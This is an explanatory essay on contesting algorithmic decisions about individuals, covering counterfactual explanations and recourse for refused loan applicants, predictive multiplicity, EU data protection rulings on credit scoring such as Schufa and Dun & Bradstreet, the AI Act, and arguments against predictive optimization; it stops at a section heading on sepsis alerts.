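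The authority sees a risk of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. One likely source of error is the choice of what the model is trained to predict. If an agency wants to know who can afford to pay but trains its model on who paid in the past, a debtor who skipped the rent to pay will count as a success, just like one with ample savings. The ranking can also seem more accurate than it is. If staff focus their calls on the people at the top of the list, those people will probably pay more often than others, partly because of the calls.

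A debtor would find it hard to show that her place on the list was wrong. She could correct a payment recorded against the wrong account and use bank statements to show that she has no money, but if she paid, the model would seem to have been right. Brokers' profiles were also less likely to be accurate for people with low incomes.

The authority wants every important decision to involve a human employee who can account for the outcome. It is unclear whether choosing whom to call first would count as an important decision. The protection also depends on people knowing about it. In a study the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a consequential decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026).

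## What an explanation lets a refused loan applicant prove

A debtor may never learn that a collection agency ranked her, but a person refused a bank loan at least knows the outcome. Many researchers hope that a good explanation would let the applicant do something about it. In an invented example, an applicant earns £30,000 a year. Her bank uses a model to estimate the probability that she will repay, and it approves only people whose estimate is above 0.80. Hers is 0.74, so the bank refuses the loan.

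### What would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that institutions give people a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

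To produce such a statement, software searches for a record x′ that is as close as possible to hers, x, but receives the opposite decision. Income and years in a job have different units, so most methods divide each difference by how much that feature varies in the training data:

distance(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature j from its own median.

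A counterfactual explanation does not require the bank to explain how its model works inside, so the bank can use a complicated model and keep most of it secret. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. If the applicant learns that her income was decisive, she can check whether the bank recorded it correctly. Without the explanation, she might have to read through tens of thousands of entries. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals provide no statistical evidence of bias.

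### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, studied recourse by asking whether someone could get a different decision from the same model by changing only things within her control. She can pay off a credit card, but she cannot become younger. For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, they look for the cheapest set of changes a:

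minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f(x + a) = +1 means that the bank would approve her after the changes, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make. If a solution exists, the bank can send her a list of options, such as cutting her credit cards from five to three. If none exists, the search proves that she has no recourse, and the bank will refuse her for as long as it uses the model.

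Ustun and colleagues tested this on records of 30,000 credit card customers, using nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly the training favoured using few features. The versions had nearly the same error rate, but some left some customers without recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted, since nobody can undo a past default. A bank could record recent defaults instead.

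In another test, the training data left out people under 35. The median young adult rejected by the model then had to change at least one feature by 66 percentile points or more to be approved, compared with 14 when the data included young people.

Ustun and colleagues warn that changes which win approval without improving a borrower's ability to repay may leave them with a debt they cannot afford. One list of changes that would win approval for a 28-year-old included falling 60 to 89 days behind on a payment.

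### Why the advice may fail her

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that an applicant who sets out to earn £45,000 may do so by changing jobs, which resets her length of employment. If the model also uses that feature, the bank may refuse her again, though nobody warned her not to change it. If she waits for a pay rise instead, her income and length of employment both increase, and she might qualify on less than £45,000.

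The choice of £45,000 is also somewhat arbitrary. An extra $5,000 of income may be equivalent to a year in the job in one lender's data, while the figure may be $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could explain the same refusal differently. The model may also change while she works towards the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to honour the explanation for a fixed period.

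To give better advice, a bank would need to know whether the applicant is ill, has a baby or is saving for a degree. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because she would have to give up privacy to receive advice meant to respect her choices. The bank also decides which interest rate the advice would help her get, and could pick the one most profitable to itself.

A method that searches for the easiest change will tend to pass over features that nobody can change, which is a more serious problem for an applicant who suspects that the decision was wrong. If her age counted heavily against her, she could still receive advice about income and conclude that the refusal was within her control. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, including any she cannot change, but a notice may list only "length of residence" without specifying whether it was too long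 or too short.

### What it means for the refusal to be wrong

Recourse assumes that the refusal was sound. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) contrasts recourse with contestation, in which the applicant claims she would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence to overturn the decision.

They distinguish three decisions, each coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, x her true record, and x̃ the record the bank holds. For people with record x, p(x) is the true probability of repayment and p̂(x) is the model's estimate. The threshold τ is 0.80.

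- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The bank approves her if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. It is what her true record justifies, given the risk the bank accepts.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. It depends on the model's estimate and on whatever the bank has on file.

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is just.

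The first two decisions often differ. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense for a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, though the bank knows it will refuse many people who would have repaid. If the applicant's true probability of repaying is 0.74, refusing her is epistemically correct, yet 74 of every 100 people like her would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues then set out four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest.

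| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true record did not justify the refusal | A wrong record, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision on some record close to hers | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a correct intuition |
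| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some record close to hers | LIME, with a correct intuition |

Only the first two levels are grounds for reversing the bank's refusal. Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar record does not show whether the bank was right about her.

### Why common explanations stop short

In a set of German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Suppose our applicant finds something similar in her own case. People expect two such nearly identical applications to get the same decision. If that expectation is right here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but she can't tell which. If the true probability of repayment is 0.85 for both applications, the bank should have approved her. If it is 0.75, the bank was right to refuse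 her and would have been wrong to approve the higher amount.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) takes many records similar to a refused applicant's, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The sign of each weight in the formula shows whether that feature raises or lowers the applicant's score. For the German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, so the formula rated the applicant a safer borrower for requesting more. If larger loans are riskier, and the formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some record nearby.

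A model can be wrong about the direction of an effect without making a wrong decision. Suppose its estimates rise from 0.72 to 0.74 to 0.76 as the amount increases, while the true probabilities fall from 0.76 to 0.74 to 0.72. All these figures are below the 0.80 needed for approval, so every refusal is correct.

Anchors, the third method, finds a short list of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision for cases similar to the applicant's. In the German data, a second, simpler model refused all 83 training applicants who had certain types of current account and wanted more than 31 months to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with an assumed rule that applicants with certain levels of savings deserve approval for loans of that length. Ten of the 83 also had those levels of savings. If the rule is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but this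 does not show that it was wrong about the other 73.

If the applicant were one of the ten and the rule had no exceptions, her refusal would be wrong. But she could then prove her case from the rule without the Anchor, once she had persuaded the bank to accept the rule. In the paper's counterexample, the rule does not apply to the person concerned.

All three arguments assume the intuition is correct, but sometimes it isn't. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

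### A wrong record

Suppose the bank's file contains a default that belongs to someone else with the applicant's name. The model gives p̂(x̃) = 0.74 with the default in her record and p̂(x) = 0.85 without it, so the same model that led to her refusal would have led to approval. This proof assumes that the model gives the right decision when it has the right facts. The bank could dispute that assumption only by questioning its own model.

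The applicant needs a new score as well as access to her file, because correcting an error may not reverse the refusal. If the correction had raised her score only to 0.78, the refusal would have stood despite the error. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative records. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, had found the wrong answer in his assessment but had no way to do this.

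Advice on how to get the loan could harm the applicant, because the bank would base it on the wrong file. The bank would tell her to earn £15,000 more when she already qualified on her present salary.

### Five equally accurate models

Now suppose the record was right. The bank made many choices when it built its model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but make different predictions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

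Imagine that the bank trains five such models on the same data and by the same procedure. They give the applicant scores of 0.74 (from the model in use), 0.78, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86. Two lead to refusal and three to approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this way of choosing a model produces a wrong decision about her:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

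If the correct decision is approval, two of the five models are wrong about the applicant, and if it is refusal, three are. A model picked at random from the five therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. The paper notes that this estimate tends to be too low when there are few models, as there are here.

The 40% describes the bank's procedure, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If her true probability is below 0.80, the bank happened to pick one of the two models that classified her correctly. She could show that, unless the bank has other grounds for its choice, it had no better reason to use the model that counted against her than any of the three that would have favoured her.

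That seems to me a good reason for a person to review the application, but a weak reason to approve the loan automatically. The five scores average 0.806, and a sixth model scoring 0.76 would bring the average below the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report such disagreement to each applicant, and to draw the rival models at random without regard to the applicant's record. Otherwise a bank could choose models that agree with its refusal.

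### Facts the model never considered

The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model has no place for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month. Perhaps only 74% of people with her record repay, but 90% of those who also have such a contract do. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. With e for the new fact, it overrules the refusal if

p(x) ≤ τ < p(x, e)

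She accepts that the bank read her record correctly and argues that it should have looked at more than the record.

The paper argues that a bank should welcome such evidence by its own standards. It offers a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the estimates are as good as the evidence allows. This is true if the bank approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.50, but it can fail if the threshold is 0.80. Suppose that every applicant looks the same, with a 0.85 probability of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75. The bank refuses the second group, three quarters of whom would have repaid, and the share of wrong decisions rises to 40%.

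The bank is still better off, because a default costs it four times as much as a lost customer. If a lost customer counts as a loss of 1, the bank's average loss per applicant falls from 0.60 to 0.475. So the bank has a reason to consider her contract, but other applicants may be worse off when it asks for more information.

### What stays out of her reach

The applicant can never show that she would have repaid this loan, because the bank did not make it. She can therefore approach normative contestability but not fully establish it. Overruling evidence brings her closest, but it may not exist. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of someone with everything against him who would have repaid after winning the lottery.

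The applicant cannot run the rival models either. Only the bank has the training data and knows how it chose its model, so she depends on the bank for evidence that its choice was arbitrary. She already has the job contract as evidence, but probably nobody has a model that estimates how much it matters. She would have to explain why the contract makes her a safer borrower, and the result would depend on negotiation.

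### Evidence for a review

Huang and Grote (2026) use a less strict standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They hold that information makes a decision contestable if it points to a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. By that standard, the odd result about loan amounts might help the applicant, although it could not overturn the refusal.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, may work best against discrimination. If a woman refused a loan learned that the bank would have approved a man with exactly the same record, she could demand a review on that basis alone. But checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. With the same record, a white woman and a man of her own race might both have been refused, while a white man would have been approved. With ten yes-or-no characteristics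 that a lender is forbidden to use, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

The check also finds no bias if the model does not use the characteristic directly. For example, changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the biased American health score, because race was not an input.

Counterfactuals can also help someone argue that a generally sound pattern does not apply to them. In Huang and Grote's example, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. A loan applicant might similarly explain that frequent job changes are normal in her trade. Both would need to know enough about the subject to see why the pattern fails for them.

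Huang and Grote consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find errors in records. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her what ratio she needed, but it might tell her about something else. It would be simpler to ask her to check the file.

Any refusal has many true counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which ones to disclose. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose a limited number of questions themselves, with help from case workers who know the law, the subject and the model.

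### The lender's objections

Lenders worry that applicants who understand a model will game it, for instance by opening a savings account and leaving it almost empty. Huang and Grote add that gaming is easier for better-off people, so it could deepen inequality. But this worry applies mainly to recourse. An applicant is not gaming the model when she gets a stranger's default removed from her file or asks how other models would have scored the same record. Applicants could submit misleading extra evidence, but a bank can check a job contract with the employer.

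The other objection is that explanations reveal trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues think a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals would prevent this, while Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations varied enough to be useful will eventually reveal the model. Both can be right, depending on the model and the number of queries. A logistic model with 16 inputs has 17 unknown numbers, and someone who could enter any values and see the exact probabilities could work out all of them with 17 well-chosen queries. It would take many more if the model were more complicated or the answers were only "approve" or "refuse". Applicants can also pool what they learn, as a German campaign tried to do with the credit score of Schufa, the country's best-known credit bureau.

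One query is enough to show the applicant what her corrected record would have scored, and it reveals very little about the model. Rival models would take the bank more work, because it would have to train them and check that each met its standards. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender that cannot support challenges to a decision should perhaps not automate it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside auditor could request explanations. If the bank gave the auditor its training data and procedure, the auditor could also train the rival models and tell the applicant only how many would have led to approval.

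## The proposed right to reasonable inferences and EU law

A loan applicant who wants to overturn a refusal depends on the bank for most of her evidence. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, gives her several rights against the bank. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that these rights cover the data that go into a model much better than the conclusions it produces, and they proposed a new "right to reasonable inferences". Since then, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled in the cases of two women whom companies rejected because of credit assessments.

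### Rights over an inference

People can challenge an inference about themselves only if they know about it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to inform people when it collects data from them or obtains data about them elsewhere. Neither duty applies when the company infers something new from data it already holds, so it can avoid notifying anyone by drawing the inference itself. Article 15 lets people request a copy of their data, but they have to know which company to ask, and the company may withhold material that would expose a trade secret.

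Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

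Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that the right to contest a decision achieves much by itself. To win, a person has to show that the company broke a rule, and outside areas such as discrimination law, few rules limit how private companies may judge people. If the company had accurate information and a lawful basis for using it, it can hear the person's objection and keep its decision.

These rights don't cover some inferences because the company never identifies the person. For example, a shopping trolley can suggest products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it.

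### An immigration file and an exam script

Wachter and Mittelstadt expected little help from the Court because of two earlier judgments. In *YS and M and S* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal documents in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts in these documents, such as an applicant's name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The authorities therefore owed the applicants only an intelligible summary of the facts. Applicants who thought the analysis was wrong had to challenge the residence decision through the ordinary procedures.

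The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, compared the analysis to a doctor's reasoning about a patient's weight. The weight is a fact about the patient, whether the doctor records it in kilos or as "obese", but the reasoning that leads the doctor to "obese" is not such a fact.

The Court took a broader view of personal data in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a candidate who wanted to see and correct his marked exam script. It held that the candidate's personal data included the examiner's comments as well as his own answers, because the comments could affect him. But it added that the scope of the rights to see and correct data depends on why the data was collected. An exam tests what a candidate knows on the day, so he could not use the right to rectification to improve his answers afterwards. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, lost some of his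 pages or failed to record their own evaluation accurately.

Wachter and Mittelstadt compare a loan application to an exam, because the applicant asks the lender to assess her and the two may disagree about the result. On their reading, she could make the lender remove a stranger's default from her file, but not make it change its opinion that she is a bad risk.

That reading is plausible but not certain. In *Nowak* the Court also wrote that the answers and comments may be checked for accuracy and "may be subject to rectification". Wachter and Mittelstadt think the Court can't have meant the content of the examiner's judgment, because all its examples concern mistakes in recording. But neither case involved a statistical prediction. A credit score estimates how often people with similar records repay, so a court could compare it with what those people actually did. There is no equivalent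 check for an examiner's opinion of an essay. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the Court might extend the right to some inferences in future.

### What the new right would require

Under the proposal, a company would have to justify an inference before using it at scale. It would explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose;
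- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The right would cover "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation, or probably will. It would also qualify if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and an institution uses it for an important decision. Unlike Article 22, the right would apply even when a human makes the final decision.

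A lender that judged borrowers by how they click around a website would have to disclose this, since few people would expect it. It would also have to disclose how much it relied on stand-ins for sensitive characteristics, such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity.

Afterwards, an affected person could challenge the inference itself as well as the decision. If a company wrongly infers that she owns her home, she can prove that she doesn't, and the company would presumably correct the entry. She can't disprove a forecast that she will default within five years, but she could argue that the lender used irrelevant data, relied on an unreliable method or overlooked something.

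Under the duty to justify relevance, someone would have had to explain why expected spending shows who needs care, which might have revealed the fault in the American health score before hospitals used it. The right would do less for a borrower who would have repaid but whose record resembles those of people who did not, because the lender could show that its method was reliable overall even though its prediction about her was wrong.

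### Objections to the proposal

A company may regard its justification for an inference as a trade secret. The EU's directive on trade secrets protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. Legal scholars think this could include customer profiles and forecasts of customers' behaviour. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that companies could justify their models to regulators instead of to the individual. That would protect the secret, but the individual would have to rely on the regulator to notice a fault that affects them.

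Companies also have the freedom to conduct business and choose their customers, and a lender might argue that freedom of expression protects its opinion of a borrower. The American judge Richard Posner argued that if people may misrepresent their character, "others have a legitimate interest in unmasking the deception". To accommodate these interests, the proposal leaves the final decision to the company, which need not change an inference just because someone objects to it. This makes the right easier to defend but much weaker, since an applicant with a good argument could still be refused a loan.

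The burden on companies depends on how many inferences the right covers. The proposal exempts exploratory research, but nearly every credit score, insurance risk score and job-match score is a hard-to-verify prediction that institutions use for important decisions. A company would need one justification per model rather than one per person, which is manageable for a bank with a million customers but harder for a small lender.

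It is also unclear who would decide what is reasonable. Statisticians have accepted ways to test reliability, but no statistical test can settle whether a lender may judge a borrower by her friends. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies should not weigh the harm to privacy against the benefit alone, and they hope for a dialogue with the people affected and with society, but they do not name a body that would make the final decision. Data protection authorities are the obvious candidates, though Wachter and Mittelstadt think it would be odd for them to rule on exam marks or immigration cases.

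Germany tried part of this idea in a 2009 law that required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and forbade them to rely on addresses alone. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite it as a precedent that is no longer in force, but the law that replaced it kept similar conditions, which did little to help a woman the courts call OQ.

### Schufa and the score that was a decision

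A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit bureau. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Schufa told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

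In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, finding no proof that Schufa had broken the German scoring rules, which allow a score only if the data are "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction. OQ could not show that the data were irrelevant because Schufa would not tell her which data it had used. A right to reasonable inferences would have put the burden of proof on Schufa.

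She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal were the only step that counted as an automated decision, Schufa would owe her no explanation, because it had not made that decision. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

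On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The credit bureau then needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and under Article 15 it must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

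This closed the gap that the Wiesbaden judges had found, but whether a score is covered depends on how the lender uses it, which an applicant cannot observe. A lender can say that the score was only one of many considerations, much as the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis did. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provides a valid exception. The judges there had already seriously doubted that it does, because the German rules cover only the use of a score.

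OQ obtained a favourable reading of the law from the CJEU five years after her complaint. The CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases, so its ruling did not itself make Schufa reveal the weights or the lender reconsider the loan.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the duty to explain

A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good, which makes the refusal hard to understand.

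Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. An invented example shows how little this reveals. Suppose that a score is the plain average of three values, and that CK gets 80 for her age, 60 for her sex and 10 for her address:

(80 + 60 + 10) / 3 = 50

All three factors have the same weight, but her address is what lowers her score. If her address were worth 70 instead, she would score 70. She can't learn this from the weights alone.

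The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic properly. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. That ruling became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further since the ruling, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

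CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. In the invented example, the values would have shown her at once that her address was the problem.

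The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The legal site datenrecht.ch reports that the company must make clear which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling CK how far her address lowered her score, and what score another address would have given her, would probably help her more than the formula alone.

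The judgment also weakened the trade secret defence. An Austrian rule generally denied people access to their data where this would expose a business secret. The privacy site datenschutz-notizen describes that rule as illegal under EU law after the ruling. According to datenrecht.ch, companies can no longer use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse access, and a regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case. Wachter and Mittelstadt had feared that trade secrets would largely block access to the reasoning behind inferences. That now looks too pessimistic, although a regulator or court can still decide against the person asking.

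CK therefore has a strong right to an explanation, but she had already won a final ruling more than five years earlier, and the agency had not complied to her satisfaction. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far. Even a perfect explanation might leave her with little to contest. If it showed that she was refused the contract because of her address, and the address was correct, she would still need a rule against judging her by where she lives. The right to reasonable inferences is meant to provide one.

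### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates inferences more directly than the GDPR does. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, developers of "high-risk" systems have to examine their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. The Act also forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers banned this use partly because they thought the inference unsound, and the Act's preamble cites scientific doubts about such systems. The ban would not stop an employer from using AI to infer diligence from a résumé.

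Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on the output of most types of high-risk system. The organisation has to describe the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. But the explanation has to come from the organisation that uses the system, which may know as little about a bought-in score as OQ's lender did.

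Some users of high-risk systems, including banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life and health cover, will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These checks begin on 2 December 2027, after the EU revised the dates in 2026, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). In May 2026, a research ethics team at the European Commission published advice on how scientists applying for EU money should do a similar assessment. The advice is to rate the danger to each right separately, from low to very high, according to how likely and how severe the harm would be. It is not binding on banks, but it shows that a bank could carefully assess the possible harm from its score without showing that the score is sound.

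### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to answer that question separately. They propose a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim about people that an institution relies on in significant decisions. When the stakes are high or the evidence is disputed, an independent assessor would examine it.

They derive the duty from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. The judgment requires any state interference with privacy to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be proportionate. They argue that if a supposed benefit depends on an inference, it should count towards proportionality only as far as the evidence supports the inference. They would apply the same reasoning to private companies through sector regulation, data protection law and the conditions attached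 to public contracts.

They apply the proposal to the employer that rejects applicants who a model predicts will leave within a year. The employer makes three separate claims, but its evidence bears on only one.

| Claim | Evidence the employer has | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers will probably leave within a year | The model predicted well among people the firm had hired | Tests on the kinds of applicants it used to reject, and a definition that separates resignation from dismissal | No automatic rejection yet |
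| Low scorers lack diligence | None | Any measure of diligence | The employer withdraws the claim |
| Rejecting low scorers improves recruitment | None | A trial of the policy, or a comparison with a validated test of job tasks | No automatic rejection yet |

More data of the same kind could help with the forecast but could not rescue the claim about diligence. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a certain record leave within a year. Perhaps those 30 lack diligence, or perhaps all 100 are diligent and 30 get better offers. The firm's records would look the same in both cases. With o for everything on record and z for the hidden trait, the authors write

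p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

The employer can use the records to estimate p(o), how common each record is, but not q(z | o), how often people with that record are diligent, because every possible q fits the records equally well. To estimate q, the employer would need an independent measure of diligence or an assumption it could defend.

Under the proposal, the employer could not treat its own uncertainty as evidence against an applicant. It would have to remove the claim about diligence from its guidance to managers and from the reasons it gives to applicants. An applicant could still offer her own evidence, for instance that a career break explains her short time in earlier jobs. That evidence would not produce a new probability, but it might show that past employees are a poor comparison for her. A reviewer with the power to disregard the score would have to consider it.

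If evidence contradicted the employer's interpretation of a score, the employer would have to suspend using the score that way and reconsider similar past decisions, including those about people who had never complained. This could make a large difference, since most rejected applicants do not know they have a score, and someone like CK can spend years pursuing a single explanation.

The proposal is untested, and Mukundan and colleagues say that a completed form would prove nothing without reviewers who know the field and have the time and independence to examine the evidence. The proposal also raises a practical difficulty, because an employer with 500 applicants for one job has to reject 499 of them, and interviews may do no better than the model. Mukundan and colleagues accept that human methods need the same scrutiny. They set no universal threshold of accuracy, and would have the assessor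 compare the score with the realistic alternatives. Assessors might well disagree about that comparison, and Mukundan and colleagues want trials to establish, among other things, whether assessors would reach consistent conclusions.

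## The general argument against predicting individuals' futures

Mukundan and colleagues would have an assessor examine the evidence for each claim an institution makes about people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) instead argues against the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes and lead institutions to make decisions about individuals based on those predictions. The paper uses college admissions to show where the boundary of this class lies.

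| How the college chooses students | Machine learning? | Decides about individuals? | Predicts a future outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity | No | Yes | No |
| A model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that ranks high schools by how well their pupils will do at college | Yes | No | Yes |
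| A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last method is predictive optimization. The definition also excludes software that forecasts which neighbourhoods will have the most crime, because the police use it to choose places, not people. Wang and colleagues do not defend the excluded methods, but they think predictive optimization needs separate treatment because decision-makers use it instead of making a rule. A college that admits whoever has the highest predicted grades no longer has to argue about what it values in a student, so the choice "seems to remove politics from policymaking".

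### From 387 texts to eight systems

To see how common such systems are, Wang and colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories about algorithms, papers from a machine-learning conference and descriptions of prize contests for data scientists. They found 47 possible applications and studied eight that have severe effects and are in wide use. Two are COMPAS and Impact Pro, the American health score. The others predict:

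- child maltreatment (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate);
- job performance (HireVue);
- dropping out of college (EAB Navigate);
- repayment of loans (Upstart);
- suicide (Facebook);
- life insurance risk (Velogica).

Developers commonly promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. The Allegheny tool's creators compared its accuracy with that of a mammogram, but in a later study, its developers found that the original estimates were too optimistic because of data leakage. The model had access to information that should have been withheld in a fair test.

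Wang and colleagues examined eight systems for seven flaws and report some evidence for all 56 combinations. In the 2023 draft, they marked the evidence as concrete for 22 and as partial or circumstantial for the other 34. They attribute the partial marks mainly to secrecy and a lack of research. That is fair, but partial evidence limits what the count can prove. Velogica, for example, has no concrete marks, and on its accuracy they note only that the company has published no details. That is a good reason to demand figures, but it isn't evidence that the model predicts badly.

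### A risk test for young drivers

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a fictional state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and get a favorable result from a model that predicts whether they will have an accident within a year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more of them.

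Accidents fall at first. But the model relies on wealth and neighbourhood, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the initial drop in accidents. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what counted against them.

The story shows how such effects could arise but not how large they would be. Wang and colleagues think that most real applications are no better and that people have merely grown used to them. That claim has to be supported by evidence about the flaws themselves.

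Earlier cases have already shown four of the seven.

| Flaw | Earlier case | Why engineering cannot remove it, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| The target differs from the construct | Health spending as a stand-in for health need | Institutions can rarely observe the construct directly |
| The training records differ from the people scored | Amsterdam's past welfare investigations | Lenders, for example, see repayment only by people they lent to |
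| Individual lives are hard to predict | The Fragile Families Challenge | Much of what decides an outcome goes unrecorded or happens later |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | COMPAS | No adjustment satisfies every measure of fairness when base rates differ |

Engineering can still reduce these flaws a great deal, as a better target did for the health score in its manufacturer's own data.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

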